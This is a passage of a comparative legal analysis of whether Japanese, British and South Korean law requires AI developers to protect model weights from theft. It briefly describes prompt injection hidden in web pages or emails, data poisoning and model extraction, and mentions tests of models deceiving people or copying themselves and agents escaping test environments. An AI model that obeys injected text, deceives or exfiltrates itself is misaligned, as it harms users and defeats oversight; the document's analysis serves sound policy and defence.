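A frontier developer could fall under both Article 6 and Article 7, because it researches AI and sells products based on it. A laboratory that trained models without planning any product might fall only under Article 6, which has weaker wording. But for most developers, Article 7 would apply before release, since it covers those who "intend" to develop or provide a product. This avoids some of the uncertainty about unreleased models under the EU and Korean laws, but the Act imposes no duty to protect the weights.

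The Act does not mention foreign companies. According to One Asia Lawyers, the responsible minister told the House of Representatives on 8 April 2025 that it covers foreign businesses that direct their activities at companies or people in Japan, for example through AI work in Japanese. A US developer that offers a Japanese-language chatbot would then have the same duty to cooperate as a developer in Tokyo.

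### Guidelines, inquiries and advice

Article 13 requires the national government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms and to take other measures so that people develop and use AI appropriately. It does not require companies to follow the guidelines, and unlike Article 32(3) of the Korean Act, it does not authorize a ministry to make binding rules.

Under Article 16, the government gathers information about AI and studies cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights and interests. It considers countermeasures and, based on its findings, gives companies and others "guidance, advice" and information, or takes "other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers point out that the government has to do this, because the article is worded as what the state is to do rather than what it may do.

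The government's power to make inquiries would probably cover the theft of model weights. Running a stolen model for fraud or cyberattacks is an improper use of AI, and the government could study how the thief obtained the model. If nobody has used the stolen copy yet, the article's wording on infringed rights fits less well, but the article also allows other research that helps to promote AI.

Article 16 does not give the government power to enter a data centre, demand security records or order a developer to change its access controls. Article 25(2) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask private parties for help when it has a particular need, but it cannot require them to help. If officials advised a developer to move its weights to a more secure server, the advice would be administrative guidance, which depends on voluntary cooperation under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act. That law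 also forbids officials to treat a company unfavourably because it declined.

Article 7 says companies "must cooperate", which more naturally means taking part reasonably in government policy, for example by answering a survey, than obeying each recommendation. If it meant that companies could not refuse the government's advice, any ministry could create a binding duty by writing a letter, without the procedure or limits that normally accompany an order.

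### Whether the government can name a company

Being named publicly could put pressure on a developer even without a fine. The law firm One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that the government has considered publishing companies' names in some cases as part of its guidance and advice. The firm treats this as a reason not to dismiss the Act and advises companies to prepare for damage to their reputation.

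The Act's text gives this idea some support. Article 16 allows the government to provide information to companies and "other people", and a public report on a serious incident could count as such information. The phrase "other necessary measures" could also cover a report like this.

But Article 16 does not mention naming companies, while Japanese laws that use naming as a sanction can authorise it explicitly. For instance, Article 30 of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act allows the labour minister to announce that an employer has ignored a recommendation. The AI Promotion Act has no equivalent, so a company named for refusing advice could reasonably argue that the government had punished it without legal authority. A factual public warning about a stolen model would be easier to defend.

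When it approved the bill, the House of Representatives' Cabinet Committee passed a resolution asking the government to protect trade secrets when investigating or advising companies, and to avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. The upper house committee adopted a similar text. These resolutions do not bind the government as a statute would, but they make aggressive use of Article 16 less likely. They could either help or hinder weight security, because a developer's weights may be a trade secret, but so may the details of the weak security that officials want to see.

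The government could probably publish facts about an incident, including a company's name if the public needed to know it, but the Act does not clearly allow it to name companies as a punishment.

### From the Basic Plan to the business guidelines

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its goal was to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. According to One Asia Lawyers, its four policies were using AI, developing it, leading on AI governance and adapting society to it. A second plan replaced it on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the same four policies and has a section on AI governance.

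Neither plan can require developers to secure model weights. Under Article 18 of the Act, a plan sets out the government's policy and the measures the government should take. If a plan called for better protection of model weights, a ministry would have to act on it, but a developer could ignore it without breaking any rule.

The Guidelines for Appropriateness, which the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025, address companies more directly. They implement Article 13 and, according to One Asia Lawyers, include foreign businesses. Security is one of ten elements that everyone should consider, alongside safety, transparency, privacy and others. The guidelines then set out five subjects for research institutes and businesses:

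- governance of AI across its life cycle, with the involvement of senior management
- transparency about training data, outputs and the limits of the AI
- safety, including measures against criminal misuse and ways to mark AI-generated content
- business continuity, so that a company can recover quickly from a failure
- consideration for the owners of the data used in training

One Asia Lawyers' summary of these subjects does not mention weights, model theft or access control. A careful company could cover theft under governance, or under criminal misuse, because a criminal might misuse a stolen model. Business continuity fits less well, since a theft does not interrupt the developer's service. The guidelines are not binding, and they deliberately avoid an absolute standard, leaving each organisation to decide what is appropriate for its technology and role.

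The AI Guidelines for Business give more practical advice. The communications and economy ministries first published them in April 2024, before the Act existed. In November 2025, an economy ministry panel described them as a complementary guide for putting the Act's policy into practice, but complained that they had grown too long. Version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, added material on the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, and of AI that controls physical machines.

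Security is one of the common principles in these guidelines. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第 1.1版）* (2025), the previous version, also has separate principles for businesses involved with advanced AI systems. Those draw on the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct for developers mentions securing model weights. The material on advanced systems is therefore the place to start for developers seeking official Japanese advice on securing weights. These guidelines are not binding either.

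### The technical guideline on AI security

In March 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) published a guideline on technical measures for securing AI, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン*. It is written for developers and providers and mainly covers large language models. If any Japanese AI guideline dealt with stolen weights in detail, one would expect it to be this one.

The guideline concentrates on two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker writes input that makes a model produce something it should not, such as confidential data from a connected database. The attacker can type the input directly or hide it in a web page or email that the model will read. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends requests that need so much computation that the service slows down, stops or becomes too expensive to run. The ministry chose these two because an attacker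 can carry them out just by sending prompts, which makes them relatively likely.

The guideline also covers three threats that need more preparation or repeated access:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data
- tampered models, which an attacker offers to others in the hope that they will build them into their own systems
- model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model many times and uses its answers to build a similar one

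Model extraction is the attack closest to weight theft, but the attacker never obtains the weight files. The attacker instead trains a substitute using the words the model produces and the probability it assigns to each one. The ministry suggests withholding these probabilities and limiting how often a user can query the model. These measures make it harder to copy the model through the public service, but they would not stop an employee with access to the weight files from taking them.

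The list of threats does not include the theft of stored weights, but the ministry does not exclude it from the guideline's scope either. It did exclude AI agents, explaining that the technology was changing too quickly to reliably identify their particular threats and countermeasures. The ministry's description of security includes preventing leaks of confidential information through unauthorised manipulation. A developer's unpublished weights are confidential information, so this description could cover an intruder who copied them. It would be harder to apply to an employee who misused legitimate access.

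Some of the general advice would also help against theft. The ministry recommends the basic protections that any information system needs, including audit logs and proper control of developers' permissions in the development environment. Following this advice strictly would limit who could reach the weights and make it easier to trace who had copied them. But the guideline does not specify how many people may have access, whether copying needs a second person's approval, or which attackers the controls should stop. The ministry leaves each organisation to choose reasonable measures for its circumstances.

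The ministry's AI Security Subcommittee (2025), which drafted the guideline, knew about model theft. An appendix to its report, *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ*, summarises the British NCSC's advice on secure AI development, including protecting models from theft and controlling access to the infrastructure they run on. The subcommittee nevertheless left theft off its own list of threats. Its experts may have thought that stealing a file was an ordinary computer security problem already covered by existing advice, and may have wanted to explain what was new about AI.

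The guideline's two worked examples support this explanation. One is a chatbot for a company's own staff and the other is a chatbot for the public. In both, the company gets its foundation model from an outside supplier, so the examples don't cover protecting the supplier's weights. The guideline is useful for a Japanese company that builds services on somebody else's model, but it gives a frontier developer little help with securing its own weights.

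### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which brings together ministries and public agencies. According to the communications ministry, it identifies threats to AI and has written guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming. It offers an evaluation tool with some security tests and is working with the National Institute of Informatics on a safety benchmark for language models.

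The institute's evaluation guide uses a definition of AI safety that expressly includes security against vulnerabilities and outside attacks. If Japan had a binding safety duty, South Korea's dispute over the word "safety" would therefore be easier to resolve there. The guide's goals also include reducing the effects of malicious attacks and human error on the whole system around a language model, which is wide enough to include a badly configured server.

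But the AI Promotion Act does not give the institute power to inspect companies or set requirements for them. The institute's guides can help developers find weaknesses, but using them is voluntary. Testing a model's answers would also reveal little about who can copy its weights.

### Applying the five questions

Article 7 is the only provision that could legally oblige developers to secure model weights. It binds private developers, but it does not mention weights, name the model as something to protect, or specify any security measure that a company must take. It has no computing threshold, so a restaurant with a booking chatbot has the same duty to cooperate as the developer of a frontier model. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Act provides only for guidance, advice and possibly publicity.

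The guidelines are more useful on what a developer should do, but they do not require the developer to do it. Article 7 does not make them binding either, because a company can cooperate with voluntary guidelines and still decide that a particular recommendation does not suit its circumstances.

Japan's AI Promotion Act therefore does not require developers to secure model weights, either expressly or by implication. The argument for an implied duty is weaker than in South Korea, because the Act contains no risk mitigation duty that could be interpreted as covering theft. Separate laws on export control, economic security and cyber defence might still apply to some weights.

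### Whether companies comply without penalties

Defenders of Japan's approach think the amount of regulation matters less than whether people have good reason to trust the technology, and they do not see the approach as a failure to regulate. One part of the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) is headed "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'".

One argument for guidelines is that ministries can revise them quickly. Ministries have updated the Guidelines for Business twice since April 2024, and the security subcommittee produced its draft in about three months. A detailed statute from 2024 might have required measures against old attacks but none against attacks on AI agents. The Diet also passed the AI Promotion Act quickly, in three months, but a bill with penalties for companies would probably have met more resistance.

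Concern for reputation can partly replace a penalty. A Japanese supplier that ignored official guidance might lose contracts with cautious customers, and few companies want to justify rejecting a minister's advice. Japanese companies have shown some willingness to join voluntary schemes. According to One Asia Lawyers, seven of the 19 organisations that published the first reports under the Hiroshima Process were Japanese. Their participation shows that companies will describe their practices in public, but it is not evidence that those practices would stop a capable thief.

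Existing law also supports the guidelines. Before the Act, the government's advisers concluded that other statutes already covered many important AI risks, including those to secrets, intellectual property and privacy. For example, the communications ministry thinks leaked data can still meet the secrecy management requirement of trade secret law if the company managed the data properly and used an AI system with the recommended protections. Following the voluntary advice can therefore help a company keep its trade secret rights. A court might also consider official guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

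Defenders could also argue that if Japanese companies hold few frontier weights, a strict Japanese rule would mostly concern foreign developers whose servers are in other countries. The rule would create political problems for Japan and might be hard to enforce.

These are good reasons to keep detailed security measures out of a statute, but less convincing reasons to impose no duty at all. A thief working for a rival looks for an exposed server or an unhappy employee, and a guideline offers no protection if the developer has declined to follow it. A law would not deter a foreign intelligence service either, but it could make the developer secure the server before anyone breaks in.

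Reputation is also a poor substitute here, because outsiders can rarely judge how well a company secures its weights. Customers notice when a chatbot gives offensive answers, but they don't see how many employees can copy the model. A company can therefore have an undeserved reputation for good security. Existing laws against theft and misuse of secrets mostly apply only after someone has taken the weights.

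Japan could combine a legal duty with flexible guidance. A short amendment to the AI Promotion Act could add a general requirement like the EU's, and the ministries could keep revising the details in their guidelines every year.

### Moves towards binding rules in 2026

The Act allows for that change. Its supplementary provisions require the government to review how the law works and take any necessary measures. The Diet committees also asked the government to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if a new risk appears that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. Because this request applies once the risk has appeared, the government might not consider regulating weight security until after a serious theft.

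The second Basic Plan goes a little further and, according to One Asia Lawyers, commits the government to using its Article 16 inquiries more flexibly and keeping the AI Promotion Act under constant review. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) adds that the plan calls for institutional, technological and organisational measures to make AI more reliable. The institutional measures could include a binding security rule, but neither account mentions a proposal for one.

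Most of the legal reform planned in 2026 aims to help reorganise work around AI. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) that the government decided on 7 July to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI, and linked the decision to the government's wish to reorganise work in this way as the population declines. The draft of the second plan, quoted in comments by the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), also called for a thorough review of laws and guidelines to promote this change across society. Such a review could remove legal obstacles to using AI without adding any duty for frontier developers.

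Japan is willing to consider financial sanctions under its personal information law. The same draft anticipated an amendment that would let companies share personal data without consent for certain statistical work and AI development, and would impose surcharges on those that broke the conditions. The surcharges would not apply to a developer that merely left its model weights exposed.

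## The United Kingdom: voluntary agreements and the AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, confirms this and lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' consent, and on non-binding memoranda with individual companies. It has also published a voluntary code on AI cyber security that covers protecting model weights.

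### The bill promised in 2024

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise in vaguer terms that month in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, the government said it would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

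Ministers never published a bill, so its likely contents are known only from reports. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence from ministers. Making the commitments binding could have created a duty to secure model weights, because the commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 include one on protecting unreleased weights. That would have depended on which commitments the bill included and how it worded them.

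Mediafax's Romanian news report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* describes a narrower plan that would have required companies to submit their language models to the institute for testing. A bill limited to testing would have left weight security to the developers.

In June 2025 the government delayed the bill. Mediafax reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright. Mediafax attributed the delay to the government's wish to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Adding copyright tied the rules for frontier models to a bitter dispute between the government and the creative industries that had little to do with safety or security.

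The next parliamentary session opened on 13 May 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists no AI bill. It does list a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about essential services and their suppliers. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister mentioned a different bill, on regulating for growth. That bill is meant to reduce unnecessary regulation.

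By September, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes. Even if passed, Sobel's bill would not regulate how developers protect their models.

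Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A bill on those subjects might not cover the theft of model weights. But the committee also thinks responsibility for preventing harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it, and for harm from stolen weights that is usually the developer.

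*Guardrails for growth* followed in November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want that bill in the next session, along with a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit the deployment of a model. Their list of ten gaps does not include weight security as a separate item, although two of the gaps come close to it:

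- Controls on training, internal deployment and containment. Containment usually means keeping an AI system inside its test environment, and the committee was writing after AI agents had broken out of theirs. Some of the same controls would make it harder to copy weights out, but they would not necessarily stop an employee who has permission to handle the files.
- Safeguards for irreversible release. This gap concerns models that a developer publishes for anyone to download. A stolen model is just as hard to recall, but the developer has not released it.

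On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for an international agreement with four guardrails, one of which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". Securing model weights would be an obvious way to do that. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

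### What the AI Security Institute does

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the science ministry. No Act of Parliament established it or gave it powers.

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told the Commons that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, which he described as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud (Parallel Parliament, 2025). "Security" in the name therefore refers to protecting the public from dangerous uses of AI, not to checking how developers protect their own files, though the theft of those files could lead to any of these uses.

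The institute also tests whether models can deceive people or copy themselves to other computers without human help. In a Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, the government's spokesperson said the institute had carried out more than 30 such tests in a couple of months, against "clear red lines". No UK statute specifies what happens when a model crosses one of these lines.

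The AI Security Institute gathers evidence on the risks of AI and informs government decisions, according to a written answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 28 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute is well funded. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its US counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

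But the institute cannot inspect a developer, give it orders or fine it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that the institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. British officials need legal authority to search private premises, as the courts established in 1765 in *Entick v Carrington*. The institute's staff would therefore have to ask to see how a company stored its weights, and the company could refuse.

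Ministers can still put public pressure on companies. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), although no AI law required them to comply.

### How the institute gets access to models

Companies let the institute test their models because its specialists may find dangerous capabilities that the companies' own staff missed, and because the companies can then tell customers and politicians that a government body has examined their models.

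Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the institute early access to frontier models, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Narayan claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, Westminster Brief reports.

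This access has been interrupted or refused before. In 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration later interrupted the institute's tests by blocking testing bodies outside the US from frontier models, and that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that the tests had resumed. One of the models was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's access to Google's models can evidently depend on US policy, even though the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

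### What the published agreements say

The government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are statements of intent with no legal force, and much of their content is about economic growth and public services.

Anthropic's memorandum covers the use of its Claude models in government and cooperation on research into AI's capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's also covers possible investment in data centres and a programme for sharing technical information with the government. Google DeepMind's gives British scientists access to its research tools and provides for an automated laboratory. Alongside the memorandum, Google DeepMind agreed a research partnership with the institute on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning and how AI affects users' wellbeing.

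None of the memoranda sets a level of protection for model weights or gives officials a right to check it. A company could tell the government how it guards its weights as part of the cooperation. OpenAI, for example, could do so through its information-sharing programme, but under the memorandum it decides what to share.

Companies' detailed terms for giving the institute access to unreleased models are mostly not public. They could include security conditions, most obviously for information or model files that a company gives the institute. A binding contract could even require a developer to protect its own copies, but it would apply only to the company that signed it, and that company might be able to end it.

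### Why testing a model doesn't show how well its weights are guarded

Testers assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack by giving it a series of hacking tasks and recording how many it completes. They might repeat the test with the model's safeguards switched off, or look for prompts that get around them. They can do all this by connecting to the model over the internet, as customers do, without knowing where the weights are stored.

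Checking how well the weights are protected requires examining the company, because the model's answers reveal almost nothing about this. An inspector would want to know how many copies exist, who can read or move them, and whether one person can do so alone. The inspector might try to break into the storage system, review the access logs, and ask what happens to employees' permissions when they change jobs.

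The tests help show which weights need the most protection. If the institute finds that a model can plan a complicated attack with little human help, thieves have more reason to steal it, and a theft could do the public more harm. The developer might then improve its security, and the government might offer help from its intelligence and cyber agencies. But the institute has no power to require a developer to improve security before releasing a model.

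### The voluntary code on AI cyber security

The science ministry published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It contains 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal and is the UK government document most directly relevant to securing model weights.

The code addresses several groups, including developers (who create or adapt AI models and systems), system operators (who run them) and data custodians (who control the data). It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it covers small software companies as well as frontier laboratories. It excludes academics who build systems only for research and do not plan to deploy them. A commercial developer that intends to sell its model could not easily use this exception, even before release.

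Under the fifth principle, developers are to keep an inventory of their assets and have ways to track, authenticate and secure them. For weights, this would mean knowing where every copy is, including old versions and backups. One provision mentions weights by name, and under it developers are to put proportionate protections in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. This provision clearly applies to a frontier developer that keeps its weights secret.

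Under the sixth principle, which covers infrastructure, developers should review who has access to their models and training systems, and separate their development environments from other systems. They should also apply least privilege, giving people only the access they need for their work. This would help against insiders as well as hackers. Another principle covers the secure disposal of models, so that a company does not leave weights on a discarded disk.

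As a description of good practice, the code is closer to a weight security duty than anything in South Korea's Article 32 or Japan's AI Promotion Act. But "proportionate" is vague. The code does not specify which of RAND's attackers a developer must be able to stop, or how many people may have access. A company could claim that SL2 was proportionate for a model that an official would want at SL4, and the code provides no way to settle the disagreement.

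The code often uses "shall" to mark what an organisation must do if it wants to claim that it follows the code. A developer that doesn't make this claim has no obligation to meet those provisions, and the code sets no penalty for claiming to follow it and falling short.

The code therefore creates no weight security duty. It names the weights and tells private developers to protect them, but it binds nobody.

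#### From the code to an ETSI standard

The government took its code to ETSI, a European standards organisation. In 2025 ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code, with the same 13 principles. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in early 2026. The ETSI text includes the code's provision on confidential weights.

Adopting the standard is also voluntary. Like other soft law, it could gain some practical force if a contract required it or a court used it to judge reasonable care, but a customer that only wants a reliable chatbot may not ask about the developer's weight files.

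Parliament could also use the standard in a law. Britain has done something similar with consumer devices such as internet-connected cameras and speakers. In 2018, the government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for these products. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then a European Standard, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. In April 2024, regulations under the Act made a few of the original guidelines compulsory, including a ban on default passwords that are the same on every device.

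This took more than five years, and most of the guidelines stayed voluntary. If the AI code followed the same timetable, a binding rule would arrive around 2030. Parliament might leave out the provision on weights, because the consumer rules began with simple measures that officials can check on a product in a shop. Officials would find it much harder to check from outside whether an AI company protects its weights proportionately.

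### Could Google DeepMind lower its own security levels?

Google DeepMind is the best test of the British approach because it develops frontier models and is headquartered in London. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Framework on how it intends to handle severe risks from its models.

The framework identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and the company tests whether its models are approaching them. The February 2025 version recommended a security level on RAND's scale for most of these capabilities: SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. A third version, published in September 2025, kept the link to RAND's scale.

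Google DeepMind described the levels as recommendations and said that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. It reasoned that strict security at one company benefits society much less if a competitor leaves an equally capable model exposed. This is a fair point, but it means that a competitor's poor security could give Google DeepMind a reason to relax its own.

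If the company decided that SL3 slowed its researchers too much and switched to SL2 for a model that accelerates AI research, it would no longer aim to protect that model from cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

Nothing in UK AI policy would prevent Google DeepMind from lowering its security from SL3 to SL2. The cyber security code is voluntary, and even if the company followed it, it could call SL2 "proportionate". Its memorandum with the government sets no security level. The AI Security Institute could object and ministers could criticise the company in public, but neither could order it to restore SL3. British courts could not enforce the promises the company made in Seoul.

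The company could also keep the published framework unchanged and quietly spend less on security. Outsiders might not notice. The institute's tests would produce the same results, since the model would not have changed.

Parliament can question AI companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sent representatives to a Commons hearing on 13 October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A hostile hearing can embarrass a company, but MPs would first have to know that its security had got worse.

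The company also has commercial reasons to protect its models, and many of its employees would probably object to weakening that protection. The strongest legal limits come from abroad. If it offers the model in the EU, Article 55 requires an adequate level of protection whatever the company's framework says. In California, Google exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold. If it has also exceeded the computing threshold, it must follow its published framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A London-based developer could therefore have to publicly justify a cut in its weight security, which no British AI rule requires.

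### Is voluntary cooperation enough?

The government defends its voluntary approach mainly by arguing that it gives the institute access to models. The institute has tested models that most governments did not see before release, although no law required the companies to provide them. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. If the institute became a regulator, developers might have lawyers check every answer before sending it.

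Supporters can also argue that the voluntary approach adapts faster. The institute can change its tests when a new risk appears, while a statute might take years to pass and longer to amend. The government says it would legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, and Narayan repeated in October that ministers would do so "wherever necessary".

Expertise is another advantage. Few civil servants have the skills to test frontier models, but the institute has been able to recruit people who do. Cooperation could also bring in the intelligence agencies to help secure weights, which a fine would not do. RAND thought a company would probably need that help to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

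Jurisdiction is also a problem. *Guardrails for growth* notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's legal reach. A British statute would be as hard to enforce on their servers as South Korea's Act, and it might annoy the US government.

Critics reply that the arrangement works only as long as the companies, and now the US government, want it to. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed an AI regulation bill, argued in February 2026 that the country could no longer accept a "wait and see, voluntary" approach. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) called for a law covering AI across the whole economy. ITPro reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said Narayan's October speech contained "no obligation on AI developers".

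Public opinion supports the critics. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Mediafax, 88% of respondents thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. The survey had no question about weight security, and supporters of that power may have no view on who should protect model weights. But the result suggests that ministers would lose little popularity by regulating frontier developers.

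MPs have had trouble with the institute as well. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply offering a date when members would be away. The delay does not make the institute's tests any worse, but Parliament needs to be able to question the institute because so much of the evidence about frontier AI passes through it.

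The government's case for voluntary arrangements is fairly convincing for testing. The company learns something useful about its model, the state learns what the model can do, and both have reason to continue. But voluntary arrangements tend to provide too little weight security, because the company pays for it while the public gets much of the benefit.

The jurisdiction argument is also weaker for Google DeepMind than for its American competitors, because British courts have authority over a company headquartered in London even if some of its weights are on servers abroad. Parliament could require the company to protect its weights suitably and to let an inspector with the right security clearance examine that protection. The institute could keep testing models under its voluntary agreements while a separate regulator handled weight security. The Commons committee proposed roughly this division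 of work in November.

The promise to legislate if voluntary arrangements fail is hard to apply to weights. Ministers find out immediately if a company stops giving the institute access to its models, but no British AI rule requires a company to tell them if it weakens the protection of its weights. The first sign of failure may therefore be the theft of a model, which cannot be reversed.

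## Other national laws that might protect weights

South Korea, Japan and the UK have no statute outside their AI rules that expressly requires developers to secure model weights. South Korea comes closest, because its industrial technology law requires companies to protect listed technologies against leaks, and a minister can add to the list without a vote in the National Assembly. Other laws in all three countries would protect some weights incidentally, for example when they are stored on a cloud service that has its own security duties.

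### Four types of indirect protection

Most of the relevant statutes punish the thief, restrict transfers of technology, protect infrastructure or protect personal data.

| Type | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes the thief | Industrial Technology Protection Act; Network Act | Unauthorised Computer Access Act; Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Computer Misuse Act 1990; National Security Act 2023 |
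| Restricts transfer | Industrial Technology Protection Act; Foreign Trade Act | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Export Control Order 2008; National Security and Investment Act 2021 |
| Protects infrastructure | Network Act | Economic Security Promotion Act; cyber defence legislation of 2025 | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018; Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Protects personal data | Personal Information Protection Act | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | UK GDPR |

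Laws against theft punish the thief but do not require the developer to secure its weights. A developer that leaves its weights on an open server does not break a hacking statute, although the intruder who copies them does. The threat of prison may deter an employee in Seoul or London, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Transfer controls bind the developer, but they regulate what it deliberately sends to others, usually abroad, and a developer has not sent anything when a thief copies its files. The controls can still help a little, because a company that needs a licence to share a technology has to know where the technology is and who can access it.

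In 2025 the export control lists of South Korea, Japan and the UK had no entry for AI model weights. The United States briefly had one, under a rule published in January 2025 that would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Governments can evidently write export controls that specifically cover weights, but such controls would not require developers to secure them.

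Infrastructure laws require private companies to take security measures, and have regulators to check them. But these laws are mainly meant to keep hospitals, power stations and networks running, and stealing weights doesn't interrupt a service. They also apply only to the systems used to provide a service, so they may not cover a research cluster where a developer keeps an unreleased model.

Personal data laws protect the people whom the data describes. They cover weights only if the weights themselves contain personal data, which is disputed.

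Trade secret law protects weights in all three countries if the owner has kept them secret. The UK's 2018 regulations apply only if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act applies only if the holder has managed it as a secret, and South Korea's equivalent has a similar condition. These laws don't require developers to secure their weights. A developer that doesn't meet the conditions isn't fined, but it loses its claim against whoever took the weights.

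### South Korea: the industrial technology law

The Industrial Technology Protection Act (in full, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology) lets the trade and industry minister designate "national core technologies", whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. Article 10 requires anyone who holds one to take the measures needed to prevent a leak, such as setting up protected zones, controlling entry to them and searching what people carry in and out.

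The Act's enforcement decree also requires holders to adopt security rules, appoint a manager and dedicated security staff, secure communications in the protected zones, keep track of the specialists who handle the technology, train them, and prepare a response to leaks. Many of these measures are aimed at employees, so they match RAND's list of attacks better than a law about hackers does. The Act doesn't fit neatly into the four types, because it requires a private company to protect the technology itself.

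If the minister designated frontier model weights, the Act would do well on most of the five questions. It binds private holders, and their duty begins with designation, so it would cover a finished model that the developer had not released. It is uncertain whether Article 32 of the AI Basic Act covers such a model. The Act also requires holders to report an actual or feared leak to the minister and the intelligence or investigating authorities without delay, even if no one has been harmed.

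In 2025 the list contained more than 70 technologies in 13 fields, including memory chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. It had no entry for large AI models or their weights. The minister changes the list by public notice, so the current version is worth checking.

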